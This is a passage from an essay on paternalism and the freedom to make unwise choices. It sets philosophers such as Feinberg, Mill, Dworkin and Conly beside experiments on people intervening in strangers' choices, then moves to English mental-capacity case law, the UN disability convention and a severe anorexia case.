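- They always coincide, or nearly always, so that we should act as if they did.
- They sometimes conflict, and then her good comes first.
- They sometimes conflict, and then her right comes first.
- They sometimes conflict, and then we have to weigh one against the other.

Feinberg holds the third view. He thinks the first is implausible in its strong form, because interference must sometimes do more good than harm. The second and fourth allow hard paternalism, and the fourth is close to Arneson's view that a real right can give way when a great deal is at stake.

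Feinberg admits that he cannot prove his view, and instead asks readers to imagine that someone wants to stop them from acting on a choice. If you have a fact wrong, you would welcome a correction. But if you disagree with the other person about what is good for you, or which risks are worth taking, you would not want their judgement to replace yours. You would hardly want anyone to rescue you if you had chosen to sacrifice your own good for a cause. Feinberg concludes, "There must be a right to err, to be mistaken, to decide foolishly". Without it, he thinks, self-rule would mean very little.

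This exercise works well for people who react as Feinberg expects, but not everyone does. He says that people who regret a choice may still not regret that nobody stopped them. But some do regret it, and a man who has lost his pension in a bad investment might wish his bank had refused the payment. Feinberg replies that later regret has no authority over the earlier choice, but this relies on sovereignty, which the exercise was supposed to support.

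On Feinberg's view, a woman who wants to open a restaurant to make her colleagues jealous has the same right to do so as a woman who has dreamed of it for thirty years. Neither has to show that her aim is worthwhile. A woman who signs the lease one afternoon against her own better judgement has this right only if her choice was voluntary enough.

### Ronald Dworkin on choices that are out of character

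Ronald Dworkin, whose account of dementia Jaworska disputes, considered two reasons for respecting people's decisions. The first, which the Prindle Institute describes as the evidentiary view, is that people are usually the best judges of their own interests. This reason does not protect the decisions of someone who admits she is acting against her interests, as many smokers do.

Dworkin preferred what he called the integrity view, on which respect for autonomy protects a person's capacity to shape her life according to her own character. The name is slightly misleading, because he did not require people to be consistent. He recognised that people often choose out of weakness or whim, and that some who are otherwise fanatical about their health still smoke. The right covers these choices too, because it protects the general capacity to lead one's own life.

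Suppose the woman has been a cautious accountant for forty years and signs the lease after one visit. Her brother correctly says that this isn't like her. Under the integrity view, he still has no authority to cancel it. If other people could undo every decision that was out of character, she could never change, and they would be deciding her character for her.

The integrity view limits this right in some cases of dementia. A person whose choices constantly contradict one another, with no settled character behind them, has lost the capacity that the right protects. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin argues that someone with severe dementia is still the same person as before, so wishes she formed while competent can still govern her care. If a woman of 85 asks every morning to buy a restaurant and every afternoon to sell it, her family should follow the instructions she left at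 60.

*Advance decisions in dementia* rejects this conclusion and argues that people with dementia keep some right to make decisions in the present because doing so gives them a sense of liberty. This seems convincing for small matters such as what to wear or when to go for a walk, where a person can enjoy deciding even if she forgets the decision within an hour, but it is less convincing for the sale of her house.

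### Trivial and confused choices

The theories differ most about choices that hardly matter and choices that rest on a misunderstanding.

Suppose the woman spends £40 on an ugly coat that she will never wear. Feinberg thinks sovereignty is all or nothing: a single foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates its sovereignty just as a squadron of fighter jets over its capital does, though less seriously. Her decision to buy the coat therefore has the same absolute protection as her decision about the restaurant, and so does a decision not to wear a seat belt. Feinberg advises liberals who find this too strict to draw the boundary of sovereignty more narrowly, around critical decisions such as careers and marriage, rather than treat seat-belt laws as small violations that other benefits can outweigh.

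The narrower boundary would probably include the restaurant and leave out the coat. But it is hard for an outsider to apply, because the same object can be trivial to one person and central to another. A headscarf may be a fashion accessory to one woman and a religious duty to her neighbour.

The other theories protect the purchase of the coat less directly. Waldron thinks trivial choices are unlikely to have rights of their own, though buying a coat would fall under a general right to use one's property. For Raz, the woman has an adequate range of options with or without the coat. Dworkin's view presumably covers the purchase, because the right protects a general capacity, though buying one coat does very little to shape her life.

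Now suppose she reads the forecast the wrong way round and invests because she thinks the restaurant has an 80 percent chance of *success*. Feinberg, as a soft paternalist, would let others stop her long enough to correct the mistake. Callaghan's test, if we extend it from morality to prudence, would not protect the choice, since nobody can reasonably disagree about what the forecast means. Dworkin's view is harder to apply. One misreading does not destroy her capacity to run her life, but we can learn little about her character from an investment she has misunderstood.

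Wright offers another defence of the right to do wrong, based on the liberal principle that a restriction must be justifiable to the person it restricts. If she does not know that her harmless act is wrong, its wrongness cannot justify the restriction to her, so the right protects only people who do not realise that they are doing wrong. Applied to imprudent choices, this argument would protect the woman who misread the forecast but not the woman who understood it and signed against her own better judgement. That seems the wrong way round, because the woman who misread it would probably thank anyone who stopped her and pointed out the mistake.

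## When may someone be stopped for their own good?

Almost everyone accepts that others may sometimes stop a person for her own good, for example when she is about to drink weedkiller because she thinks it is lemonade. People disagree about what else has to be true before anyone may step in. Mill allowed very little interference and Feinberg somewhat more. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, an economist and a legal scholar, favour steering people without forbidding anything. Sarah Conly, an American philosopher, would ban cigarettes.

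### Mill's harm principle

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people, a rule now called the harm principle. He wrote that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." The principle limits public opinion as well as the law, so the neighbours of a 60-year-old woman who wants to open a restaurant may not punish her for being foolish. They may still reason with her, plead with her and think less of her.

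Mill knew that foolish people usually hurt someone besides themselves. He argued that society may act when a person breaks a definite duty or puts others at definite risk. Society should not punish a man just for being drunk, but it may punish a policeman for being drunk on duty. If a man spends so much that he cannot pay his creditors, the law may punish him for breaking his duty to them, and it could do so even if he had put their money into a very prudent investment.

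In Mill's example of the unsafe bridge, a passer-by may seize a man who is about to cross if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only dangerous and might hold, Mill says that only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think. The restaurant is like the second case, because an 80 percent chance of failure is a danger and not a certainty. Mill would therefore tell the adviser to warn the woman and then let her sign, though perhaps not on the afternoon when she has just walked round the premises with a friend, since she may be too excited to think.

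Mill says he relies on utility and not on any abstract right, so he should accept a ban that clearly did more good than harm. Gerald Dworkin argues that a utilitarian case like Mill's can establish only a presumption against interference, not an absolute prohibition on it.

Mill's best reply is that a majority understands its own interests fairly well, and judges those when it forbids conduct that harms others, but when it forbids purely personal conduct, its members are judging what is good for people unlike themselves, or simply forbidding what disgusts them. His examples include the Puritans, who put down music, dancing and the theatre wherever they had the power. He admits that we can imagine an ideal public that forbids only what universal experience has condemned, but he asks where one has ever existed.

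This is a good reason for a firm rule if nobody can tell useful interventions from harmful ones in advance. If people can tell them apart, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they can write the exceptions into the rule. Mill himself made an exception that few readers would now accept, which was that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" as long as it improved them. Mill, who spent most of his career at the East India Company, was exempting people from his principle because he considered their judgement worse than his own, and he would not let his neighbours treat each other that way.

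### When is a choice voluntary enough?

Arneson's *Mill versus Paternalism* calls Feinberg's soft paternalism "a very severe hedging" of Mill's ban on paternalism, because it lets the state stop people whose choices are not voluntary enough.

Threats, drink, grief or a compulsion to gamble are reasons to doubt that the woman's decision is really her own, rather than reasons to think that a restaurant is a bad thing for her to want.

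Feinberg asks for more voluntariness when the possible harm is large or hard to undo, and there are two good reasons for this. The first is that wrongly allowing such a decision can do more harm than wrongly delaying it. Suppose the bank cannot tell whether the woman understands the risk. If it holds up a sound decision for a week, she loses a week, or at worst the lease. If it lets a confused decision through, she may lose her savings for good. If she were only buying a £40 coat, a week of questions would be worse for her than wasting the £40.

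The other reason is that people can usually correct decisions they made in a bad state. A grieving woman who buys the coat can return it when she feels better, but if she kills herself, she can't reconsider later with a clearer head. The same slight confusion therefore matters much more when a choice is irreversible.

According to the course notes *Liberty-Limiting Principles and Justifications for Law*, Feinberg thinks that when someone chooses to take an extreme risk, others may presume that the choice is not voluntary until the person shows that it is. He imagines a patient who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If the patient insists that the drug is harmless, he is mistaken, and the doctor may refuse. If he says he wants to be harmed, there is reason to suspect that he is ill. The hard case is the patient who accepts that the drug will harm him and says the pleasure is worth it.

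This presumption may let officials practice hard paternalism while calling it soft. If foolishness is evidence that a choice is not voluntary, and large risks require more voluntariness, then a strict official can call any very risky choice he dislikes involuntary. Feinberg's defenders can reply that a person can rebut the presumption without agreeing with the official. The woman could repeat the 80 percent figure correctly, explain what she would live on if the restaurant closed, and give the same answer two weeks later. Legal tests of mental capacity work in a roughly similar way. If the official still stops her, he is no longer a soft paternalist. This reply seems adequate in principle, but it depends on officials accepting answers they think are foolish.

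Other critics think soft paternalism protects too few people. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) points out that Feinberg's all-or-nothing view of sovereignty forbids even slight coercion to prevent a great harm that someone has chosen to risk. For example, it would forbid forcing such a person to wear a seat belt, which takes two seconds to fasten and can prevent paralysis. Russ Shafer-Landau writes in *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005) that Feinberg once convinced him but that he is now less sure. This makes him uneasy because he has strong liberal instincts and would like to justify them.

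### Steering without forbidding

Thaler and Sunstein call their view libertarian paternalism. They argue roughly as follows:

1. People often fail to get what they themselves want, because of inertia, inattention and other predictable weaknesses.
2. Somebody has to arrange the options people choose from, and every arrangement influences what they choose.
3. It is therefore better to arrange the options so that people are more likely to get what they want, while leaving every option open.

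One of their best-known examples is a pension scheme called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agree now to save part of their future pay rises. Giving up part of a future rise bothers people less than a cut in their current pay. In the woman's case, the bank could hold large transfers for a week by default and let her click a button to send the money at once.

The second step proves less than it seems to. A cafeteria's food has to be in some order, but nobody has to choose that order with the aim of changing people's diets. A manager who sets out the food at random influences what people eat without trying to. Thaler and Sunstein still need to show that deliberate influence is better than random influence. This is not hard to show when the aim is one people share, such as saving enough for old age.

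A more serious worry is that many nudges work only because people reason badly. Patients are more willing to have an operation when told that 90 percent survive than when told that 10 percent die. An adviser could likewise frighten the woman with "80 percent fail" or encourage her with "one in five succeeds". Honest persuasion gives a person reasons and lets her act on them, but a nudge of this kind gets her to the better choice without giving her reasons, and she will reason just as badly next time.

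Defenders reply that reminders, warnings and clear forms are also nudges, and that these help people think. They add that nudges need not be secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default option worked just as well when researchers told people it was a default and explained why they had chosen it. The adviser can also give the woman both figures.

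Making everyone choose may be no more respectful than setting a default. Sunstein (2017), in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, points out that people often do not want to choose, and that an institution overrides their wishes when it makes them do so. Someone who finds money boring might prefer a sensible default to a form with twelve boxes.

Many people dislike nudges even when they share the goal. Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, asked students in Germany, Israel and the United States about imaginary government policies. Depending on the country and the policy, between 28 and 53 percent felt negatively about the nudge. Between 55 and 67 percent would rather have the government label healthy food than play background music that made people choose it, even if the music worked better. Some students also seemed to opt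 out of a savings plan in protest, since more students joined when the government was not involved. They worried mainly about manipulation and where such policies might lead.

### Conly's case for bans

Conly thinks libertarian paternalism is a poor compromise, because it manipulates people and still lets many of them ruin their health. In *Against Autonomy* (2012), she argues for coercion instead:

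1. People make predictable errors. They are too optimistic about their own chances, for example, and give too little weight to the distant future.
2. As a result, they often defeat their own ends. Most smokers want to live a long time, and many wish they had never started.
3. Information and nudges leave much of this harm in place.
4. Respecting people does not require deferring to judgement that is known to be faulty.
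5. A government may therefore ban something if the ban serves people's own long-term ends, works, does more good than harm, and is the most efficient way to prevent the harm.

Conly would ban cigarettes even for smokers who know the risks and have thought about them, which makes her a hard paternalist in Feinberg's sense. But she claims only to know better than smokers how they can get what they want, not what they should want. Whether people would have a stable set of wants once their errors were corrected is a separate question.

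A smoking ban is hard to justify to a smoker who knows the risks and does not want to stop, because it gives her nothing she wants in return. Conly can reply that almost every rule restricts some people who would have been fine without it. Requiring a prescription for strong painkillers, for example, inconveniences patients who would have taken the right dose anyway. The case for a ban then depends on how many smokers would be better off by their own standards, and how much the others would lose.

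This makes her argument much stronger for cigarettes than for restaurants. Nicotine is addictive, so a smoker's early choices make her later ones less free. Mill opposed enforcing contracts in which people sold themselves into slavery, because such a contract destroys the freedom that would normally justify respecting it. A paternalist can make a similar but weaker argument about addiction. Opening a restaurant doesn't have this effect. Many people who open one also want to try it as much as they want to succeed, so a ban would defeat one of their own ends. Conly's conditions would probably not justify stopping the woman, unless she wanted a secure old age more than anything else.

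### The insult

Even a ban that made everyone healthier might be wrong because of the attitude behind it. Seana Shiffrin, in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), argues that a paternalist substitutes her judgement for another person's, on a matter that is properly that person's to decide, because she thinks her own is better. Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), similarly argues that paternalists act on a low opinion of someone's ability to run her own life, even when she has the relevant information. Shiffrin and Quong both think this insults the person by treating her as less than an equal.

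This account explains cases that are hard to describe as a loss of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a father who thinks one of his children is bad with money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money and can do everything he could do before, but he has good reason to feel insulted.

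Under this account, some refusals also don't count as paternalistic. Shiffrin argues that a court may decline to enforce a grossly unfair contract because it doesn't want to help one person exploit another. The court need not think the victim is a fool. Likewise, a bank can refuse the woman a loan without thinking she is incompetent.

Conly has a good answer to part of the objection that paternalism is insulting. If everyone, including lawmakers, makes the same predictable errors, then a ban on cigarettes does not rank some people below others. It would be strange to feel insulted by a claim about all human beings, such as that they are too optimistic.

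Acting on a judgement can be insulting even when the judgement is true. Suppose a grandmaster watching you play chess in the park reaches over and moves your bishop. You know he plays better than you do and would not mind his saying so, but you mind the move because it was your game. Similarly, if half the country smokes and the other half votes to stop them, the voters may be right about the risks, but they have also decided for the smokers how much pleasure a year of life is worth.

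The chess example suggests that the insult comes from taking over a decision that belongs to someone else. If so, the insult objection depends on an argument about which decisions belong to whom, such as Feinberg's argument for personal sovereignty. The objection still helps explain why people mind so much when others take over their decisions. But it seems that other reasons can outweigh the insult, since most people would accept being insulted if it saved their lives.

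### Offers that nobody had to make

Before asking whether to ban a harmful option, one can ask whether anyone should have offered it. Economists often assume that an extra option cannot hurt a rational person, because she can ignore it. In *Devil's Offers* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, questions whether this holds for real people. He quotes a scene from John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, set in a rich future society with superintelligent machines. A father warns his son that their society will indulge his every vice and let him destroy himself, because it forbids nothing that harms only the person who does it.

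Yudkowsky doubts that people with ordinary human weaknesses gain anything when someone far more powerful gives them new and easy ways to ruin themselves. This seems right for some options. A slot machine in a corner shop does little good for customers who are drawn to gambling. It harms those who cannot resist it, and it makes life harder for the recovering gambler who does resist, because she has to refuse it every time she buys milk.

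This does not apply to every tempting option. A wine list, for example, tempts alcoholics but pleases nearly everyone else. Someone also has to decide which offers are harmful, and if only one supplier can make an offer, its refusal has much the same effect as a ban. Still, declining to create a new harmful temptation for someone is different from taking away something she already has.

Mill came close to the same distinction when he asked whether people should be free to run a gambling house as well as to gamble. He saw considerable force in the argument that the state may keep people away from "solicitations which are not disinterested", so that they choose for themselves, wisely or foolishly. He left the question open, but his reasoning supports restricting the sale and advertising of cigarettes more than it supports punishing smokers, and controlling a landlord's sales tricks more than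 controlling the woman.

### When people can correct a stranger's mistake

Each of these positions makes assumptions about the people who intervene. *Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) observed what more than 14,000 Americans did when they could intervene.

Each participant could intervene in a stranger's choice between a certain $4 and a gamble with an even chance of $10 or nothing. The stranger had the odds wrong and was about to choose the gamble. The participant knew this, and also knew that the stranger would prefer the $4 if he understood the odds. Some participants could tell the stranger the correct odds, while others could only take the gamble away. Either intervention led to the stranger getting the $4. The experimenters carried out one in five of the decisions with real money.

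In the first study, about 86 percent of participants who could inform the stranger did so, but only about 32 percent of those who could remove the gamble did. Whether the stranger had miscalculated the odds or received false information made little difference. Republicans behaved much like other participants.

These participants were more reluctant to remove the gamble than Feinberg's theory requires. The stranger's choice rested on a false belief that they could not correct, so the case resembles Mill's bridge when there is no time for a warning. Yet about two thirds left the gamble in place. They may have felt that a $4 loss was too small to justify stepping in, which would fit Feinberg's view that small harms call for less interference. The experiment cannot show whether the same people would stop someone from crossing an unsafe bridge.

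A second study added a group who simply had to give the stranger either the $4 or the gamble. About 70 percent gave him the $4. Bartling and colleagues then worked out how many people of each type there were by comparing the groups:

- About 35 percent removed the gamble when they could. They are "welfarists", who care about how well the stranger does, and they judge this by his own preferences.
- The difference between 70 percent and 35 percent, about 34 percent after rounding, thought the $4 was better for him but would not take away his choice. They are libertarian paternalists.
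- About 17.5 percent would not even inform him. The researchers count them as welfarists who thought the gamble was better for him.
- The remaining 13 percent or so fit neither type.

These shares depend on assumptions, because each participant faced only one of the situations. The third group is the least convincing, because a person who thought a stranger's bonus was none of her business would also have declined to inform him, and the method would count her as preferring the gamble.

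The second study also gives a reason to be cautious about people who intervene. About 30 percent of participants gave the stranger the gamble although they knew he would not want it if he understood it. The gamble pays $5 on average, so they may have thought it was the better deal. Participants who liked taking risks were the least likely to give him the safe $4, which suggests that some of them chose according to their own tastes.

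### When people dislike a stranger's values

In Bartling's experiment, the stranger was mistaken by his own standards. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied what people do when a stranger may not be mistaken at all. They gave 303 people in Cologne control over which payments another person could choose from. One menu offered

- €15 in six months,
- €2 today and €12 in six months, or
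- €4 today and €2 in six months.

The participants could send the other person a message, mark an option as a bad idea, or remove options, as long as they left at least one. Across the main menus, they removed the least patient option about 33 percent of the time and the most patient one 5 percent. About 38 percent never removed anything. One explained, "I will not dictate anyone's choice, even though I have a strong opinion."

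People who removed options mostly meant well. In about two thirds of the cases where they restricted someone, they said the smaller set was better for that person. But removing an option could not spare the other person a struggle with temptation, which would have been one of the better reasons for removing a harmful one. He had to rank all three options without knowing which were available, so he faced the tempting one anyway.

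Ambuehl and colleagues tested two explanations of how the participants decided what was good for a stranger. People might try to protect others from weaknesses they have themselves, as a heavy drinker might want higher taxes on alcohol, or they might want others to live up to their own ideals. The results clearly supported the second explanation. Participants who were patient with their own money imposed more patience on others, and among those who ever restricted anyone, the most patient set limits about €1 stricter than the least patient. When the researchers asked about a tax on alcohol in Switzerland, which these participants in Germany would not have to pay, frequent binge drinkers were less likely to support it, and smokers were less likely to support a tobacco tax.

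The participants also tended to assume that other people would choose as they would themselves, so patient participants thought their strict limits would rarely stop anyone. Among the most patient quarter of those who restricted others, about 30 percent underestimated how many people their limits would stop, compared with 9 percent of the least patient quarter. Giving participants better information about what others chose did not remove the bias. However, most participants overestimated how restrictive they had been, so the experiment does not show that people who intervene generally restrict others more than they intend.

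These findings partly support Mill's suspicion that the public judges by its own preferences. When participants knew little about the other person, they relied on their own values. But Mill overstated the point, because participants did respond to what they learned about the person. They were stricter with people who called themselves impatient and regretted it than with impatient people who were happy.

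Unlike these amateurs, who were playing for small sums, the woman's adviser has studied hundreds of restaurants. That expertise should help in estimating the failure rate, but it may not help in judging whether the risk is worth taking. Ambuehl and colleagues cite research in which professional financial advisers also tended to steer clients towards the options the advisers chose for themselves. A cautious adviser may be right about the 80 percent failure rate and still misjudge how much opening a restaurant matters to a woman who has wanted one for thirty years.

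Conly's proposal partly avoids this problem, since a government can ask smokers what they want instead of guessing. This gives rules based on evidence an advantage over a bank clerk's hunches. But voters and officials still decide which habits to investigate, and the answers about alcohol and tobacco suggest that they will start with habits they don't have themselves.

### Does it matter what most people would accept?

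In the experiments, most people favour informing someone about a choice and oppose removing it. This doesn't settle whether informing is right and removing is wrong, because people can support the same policy for incompatible reasons. In Bartling's experiment, the majority for informing included both people who would also have removed the gamble and people who thought removing it was unacceptable, so they did not share a single principle.

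Approval of a nudge also depends on who is nudging and for what aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments in which people on the left supported nudges when researchers illustrated them with liberal aims and opposed them when the aims were conservative, while people on the right did the opposite. Both groups seem to have judged the aim more than the method.

Mill's objection to majorities applies here too. If most people in a country find pork disgusting, a ban on pork may be very popular, but the few who want to eat it still have a complaint. Unpopularity doesn't prove that a restriction is wrong, either. Most of Bartling's participants would not take a $10 gamble away from a stranger, but the lives saved by a seat-belt law could still justify it.

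The argument that rational people would accept some paternalism as insurance against their own lapses depends on the agreement of the people who might be stopped. A poll of bystanders is a poor substitute. If the woman had asked her bank in advance to hold any very large payment for a week, her request would do more to justify the delay than the approval of all her neighbours.

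## How does the law treat unwise decisions?

If the woman who wants to open a restaurant is healthy and understands the odds, no English court will stop her just because the plan is foolish. Courts and lawmakers find the question harder when someone has an intellectual disability, a mental illness or dementia. Relatives, doctors and officials have long made decisions for people with these conditions, and many legal rules about the freedom to make mistakes began as attempts to limit that practice.

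### The dignity of risk

The idea behind many of these rules is called the dignity of risk, after Robert Perske's *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972), whose title uses the term then common for people with intellectual disabilities. Perske ran an association for disabled children in Omaha, Nebraska, and had toured Denmark and Sweden, where staff deliberately let disabled people take ordinary risks.

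In Stockholm, he found youth clubs that admitted disabled people as full members only after they had learned to travel to the city centre alone. Club leaders took groups to unfamiliar districts and expected them to find their own way home. In Örebro, a 19-year-old with Down's syndrome worked a punch press that could have crushed his hand. Deaf men in a workshop there used heavy lathes, and because they could not hear a machine about to break, their foreman taught them to watch for it. Some homes for disabled people had spiral staircases from which a careless resident could fall and die.

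Perske thought that removing all such risks stops people from developing and harms their dignity, because it treats them as incapable and teaches others to see them that way. He describes staff at an institution searching freezing woods for a lost ten-year-old boy. Two teenage residents asked to help and, after waiting for their request to go through official channels, found him.

But Perske defended only a "fair and prudent" share of risk for disabled people, suited to their abilities and normal for other people in the same situation. The punch press was no more dangerous for the young man than for any other Swedish factory worker. This argument for equal treatment is strong for ordinary risks, since a staircase that is safe enough for one family is hard to call too dangerous for another. It is much weaker for risks that nearly everyone thinks are mad.

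His evidence is also thin. He reports what he saw on a study tour, without counting injuries or comparing people's skills. He suggests that workers stayed safe because their foremen expected them to, but he acknowledges that this is conjecture.

### The Mental Capacity Act

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects imprudent choices more directly. It begins with five principles:

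- Everyone must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that he lacks it.
- Nobody may treat him as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help him have failed.
- Nobody may treat him as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision".
- Anyone who decides for a person without capacity must act in that person's best interests.
- Before acting, they must consider whether something less restrictive would work.

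Mental capacity always concerns a particular decision at a particular time. A person fails the functional test if he cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate his decision. He lacks capacity only if he fails this test because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Whoever says that a person lacks capacity must prove it on the balance of probabilities.

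Suppose the woman has early dementia. If she cannot remember the 80 percent figure long enough to think about it, she may lack capacity to invest in the restaurant, though she can still decide to buy a coat. If she can understand the figure, remember it and weigh it against what she wants, she has capacity and may decide for herself.

The Act resembles soft paternalism but allows intervention in fewer cases. If a healthy woman had misread the forecast, Feinberg would let others stop her briefly, but under the Act nobody could take over her decision, because she has no impairment.

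### A man who refused to lose his leg

Much of the functional test comes from an earlier case, Re C, which *The Right to Choose* (1994) describes. C was 68 and had paranoid schizophrenia. He had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, when he developed gangrene in his foot. A surgeon thought he would soon die without a below-knee amputation, and that milder treatment gave him at most a 15 percent chance of survival. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one."

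C agreed to a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue, which ended the immediate danger. But the hospital would not promise never to amputate, so he asked the High Court to forbid it.

The judge, Mr Justice Thorpe, considered whether C could take in and retain the information, believe it, and weigh it. C had delusions of persecution, but there was no evidence that he blamed the staff for the condition of his foot. Thorpe concluded that C understood the treatment and believed the information "in his own way", and ordered the hospital not to amputate without his consent, then or in the future.

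The case is an important precedent, but C's choice was less unwise than it first appeared. He was recovering by the time of the hearing, and amputation carried a 15 percent risk of death. Other patients have lost similar cases. In one reported by The Independent, a judge found that a man with severe gangrene lacked capacity, which allowed doctors to sedate or restrain him and remove part of his leg.

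### A woman who refused dialysis

The Court of Protection, which decides disputes under the Act, faced a harder case in MacDonald's *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015). A woman of about 50 had damaged her kidneys in a suicide attempt. One of her doctors put her chance of recovering kidney function at 85 to 95 percent, though it was falling as the weeks passed. She refused dialysis, without which she would probably die within days.

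Most people would understand some of her reasons, such as pain, exhaustion and the fear of needing dialysis for life. Her more unusual reasons were that she dreaded growing old and poor, and thought she would never regain the "sparkle" of her life with money, parties and admirers.

The hospital accepted that she could understand and retain the information and communicate her decision, but argued that a personality disorder prevented her from using or weighing her good prognosis. Two psychiatrists agreed, because she seemed to reject the prognosis and seemed unable to imagine recovering. A third thought she had capacity, but MacDonald found serious shortcomings in his report.

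MacDonald decided the hospital had not proved its case. The woman had said several times that she knew she might recover. Her doctors had been less consistently optimistic than the psychiatrists assumed. The day before one of her refusals, a doctor had told her that nobody could predict how long recovery would take or how complete it would be.

MacDonald's most important point was that being unable to weigh a fact is different from weighing it and giving it no weight. If the law required the woman to give weight to a long life, it would require her to have ordinary values. He thought one psychiatrist had set the test too high by looking for a "balanced, nuanced, used and weighed position". He concluded that she was "sovereign" over her own body and mind, a word he took from Mill, and added that her doctors could keep trying to persuade her.

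The distinction is sound but hard to apply, because in both cases a patient hears a good prognosis and still refuses treatment. MacDonald relied partly on the woman's daughters, who said that her reasons fitted her lifelong values. This kind of evidence helps people who have always been unusual. It could count against a cautious accountant who develops a mental illness and then decides, for good reasons, to risk her savings on a restaurant.

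### Do capacity tests smuggle in a judgement about wisdom?

The Act does not allow anyone to infer incapacity merely from an unwise decision, but an assessor's opinion of the decision can still affect the result of the assessment in several ways.

Whether a decision seems unwise can affect who gets a capacity assessment. Doctors have little reason to question the capacity of a patient who agrees with them. If assessors see only people who refuse treatment, and wrongly find one in ten of the capable ones incapable, then a tenth of capable people who refuse treatment lose the right to decide, while everyone who accepts it keeps that right.

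It can also reverse the burden of proof. 39 Essex Chambers' *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB* reports on a 2014 case about another amputation. One doctor had written that the patient was "unable to clearly show that she had considered the option", and another that "one needs to be certain of her capacity". The judge objected that these statements were hard to reconcile with the Act, under which the hospital had to prove that she lacked capacity.

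The danger of a choice can also affect an assessment of capacity. In Re C, the man's psychiatrist was sure he could not decide for himself. But nobody had told her that the smaller operation had made his death less likely, and Thorpe thought her belief that he was about to die had influenced her view of his capacity. Judges have warned that everyone involved in such cases, including themselves, may feel drawn towards the more protective outcome.

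In *Re T (An Adult) (Consent to Medical Treatment)* (1992), Lord Donaldson said that a patient's capacity must be "commensurate with the gravity of the decision". Like Feinberg's sliding standard of voluntariness, this makes it harder to refuse a life-saving transfusion than to accept one. The court set aside the refusal of a woman with no mental illness because her mother had pressed her to refuse and she may not have known that her life could depend on a transfusion.

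Some extra caution is reasonable for grave decisions, since they usually have more consequences to understand. But if an assessor asks for more evidence of capacity *because* he dislikes the choice, he is judging its wisdom. He can check for this by imagining the patient reasoning the same way and reaching the opposite conclusion. A patient who says "I trust my doctors, so go ahead" has not given a balanced and nuanced position either, yet few doctors would doubt her capacity.

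The functional test does not require assessors to judge whether a decision is wise, but they can easily do so, especially when deciding whether someone can "use or weigh" information. A psychiatrist in the dialysis case accepted that this was the hardest part of the test because it involves so much subjective judgement. Judges in both the JB and dialysis cases noticed when doctors asked too much of a patient, but most assessments presumably never reach a judge.

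### A right to make mistakes

The United Nations committee on disability rights wants governments to stop using capacity tests to take decisions away from people. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. The committee's *General comment No. 1* (2014) interprets this as a ban on all "substitute decision-making", in which someone else decides for a person based on her supposed best interests.

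The argument depends on distinguishing mental capacity from legal capacity. Mental capacity is a person's skill at making decisions, which varies. Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and act on them, for example by signing a contract. The committee thinks everyone has legal capacity simply by being human, and therefore that poor decision-making skills never justify taking it away.

The committee objects that authorities apply functional tests in a discriminatory way to disabled people, and that those who use the tests presume to assess accurately "the inner-workings of the human mind". The dialysis case suggests the second objection is fair, since several doctors who saw the same patient within a few weeks disagreed.

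Under the English Act, this second objection has some force. If the woman refuses to think about the forecast because she is stubborn, she keeps control of her money. If her sister refuses in the same way but has a diagnosed personality disorder, a court might find that the sister cannot weigh the information. Dropping the requirement of an impairment would treat them equally, but it would also let courts overrule healthy people who are stubborn. The committee would instead let both women make their own decisions.

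The committee says that measures to protect people from supporters who might threaten, deceive or manipulate them must still respect the right "to take risks and make mistakes". Theresia Degener, a committee member, told UN News in *Respect right of persons with disabilities to make their own choices* (2014) that disabled people should have the freedom to choose "no matter how much support they need".

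When nobody can find out what a person wants, even after serious efforts, the committee would have others act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences instead of her best interests. Suppose a man who always gave a tenth of his income to his church suffers a severe brain injury and can no longer communicate. Someone acting in his best interests might stop the gifts to pay for better care, while someone interpreting his will would probably continue them. The contrast is less sharp in England, where judges must consider a person's past wishes and values, though only as one factor among several.

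Governments have interpreted Article 12 very differently, and many still allow guardianship. The committee still calls for abolishing all substitute decision-making, as in its recommendations to North Korea collected by the International Disability Alliance (2025).

### Severe anorexia

The committee's view is hardest to accept when an illness seems to be producing the preference. The English courts have repeatedly considered one such case since 2023, that of an autistic woman, now 26, who has had anorexia since she was about ten. They call her Patricia.

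In 2023 Mr Justice Moor found reason to believe that Patricia lacked capacity to decide about her treatment, but ruled that feeding her by tube under restraint was not in her best interests. She had begun to eat more, and previous forced feeding had distressed her greatly without lasting benefit. By early 2025 she was close to death. Specialist units could not or would not admit her while his order stood, so her parents and aunt asked the court to lift it.

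Arbuthnot (2025), in *Patricia's Father & Ors v Patricia*, agreed to do so. She concluded that the earlier order had placed an "impossible burden" on Patricia, who could get treatment only by agreeing to it, which her anorexia prevented. But Arbuthnot described the harms and benefits as "nearly equal". A hospital consultant who knew Patricia well still opposed forced feeding, although clinicians said that some patients later thank the people who made them gain weight.

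Unlike the dialysis patient, who wanted to die and would achieve that by refusing treatment, Patricia wants to live and to travel. Those who override her refusal can therefore say that they are serving her own aims.

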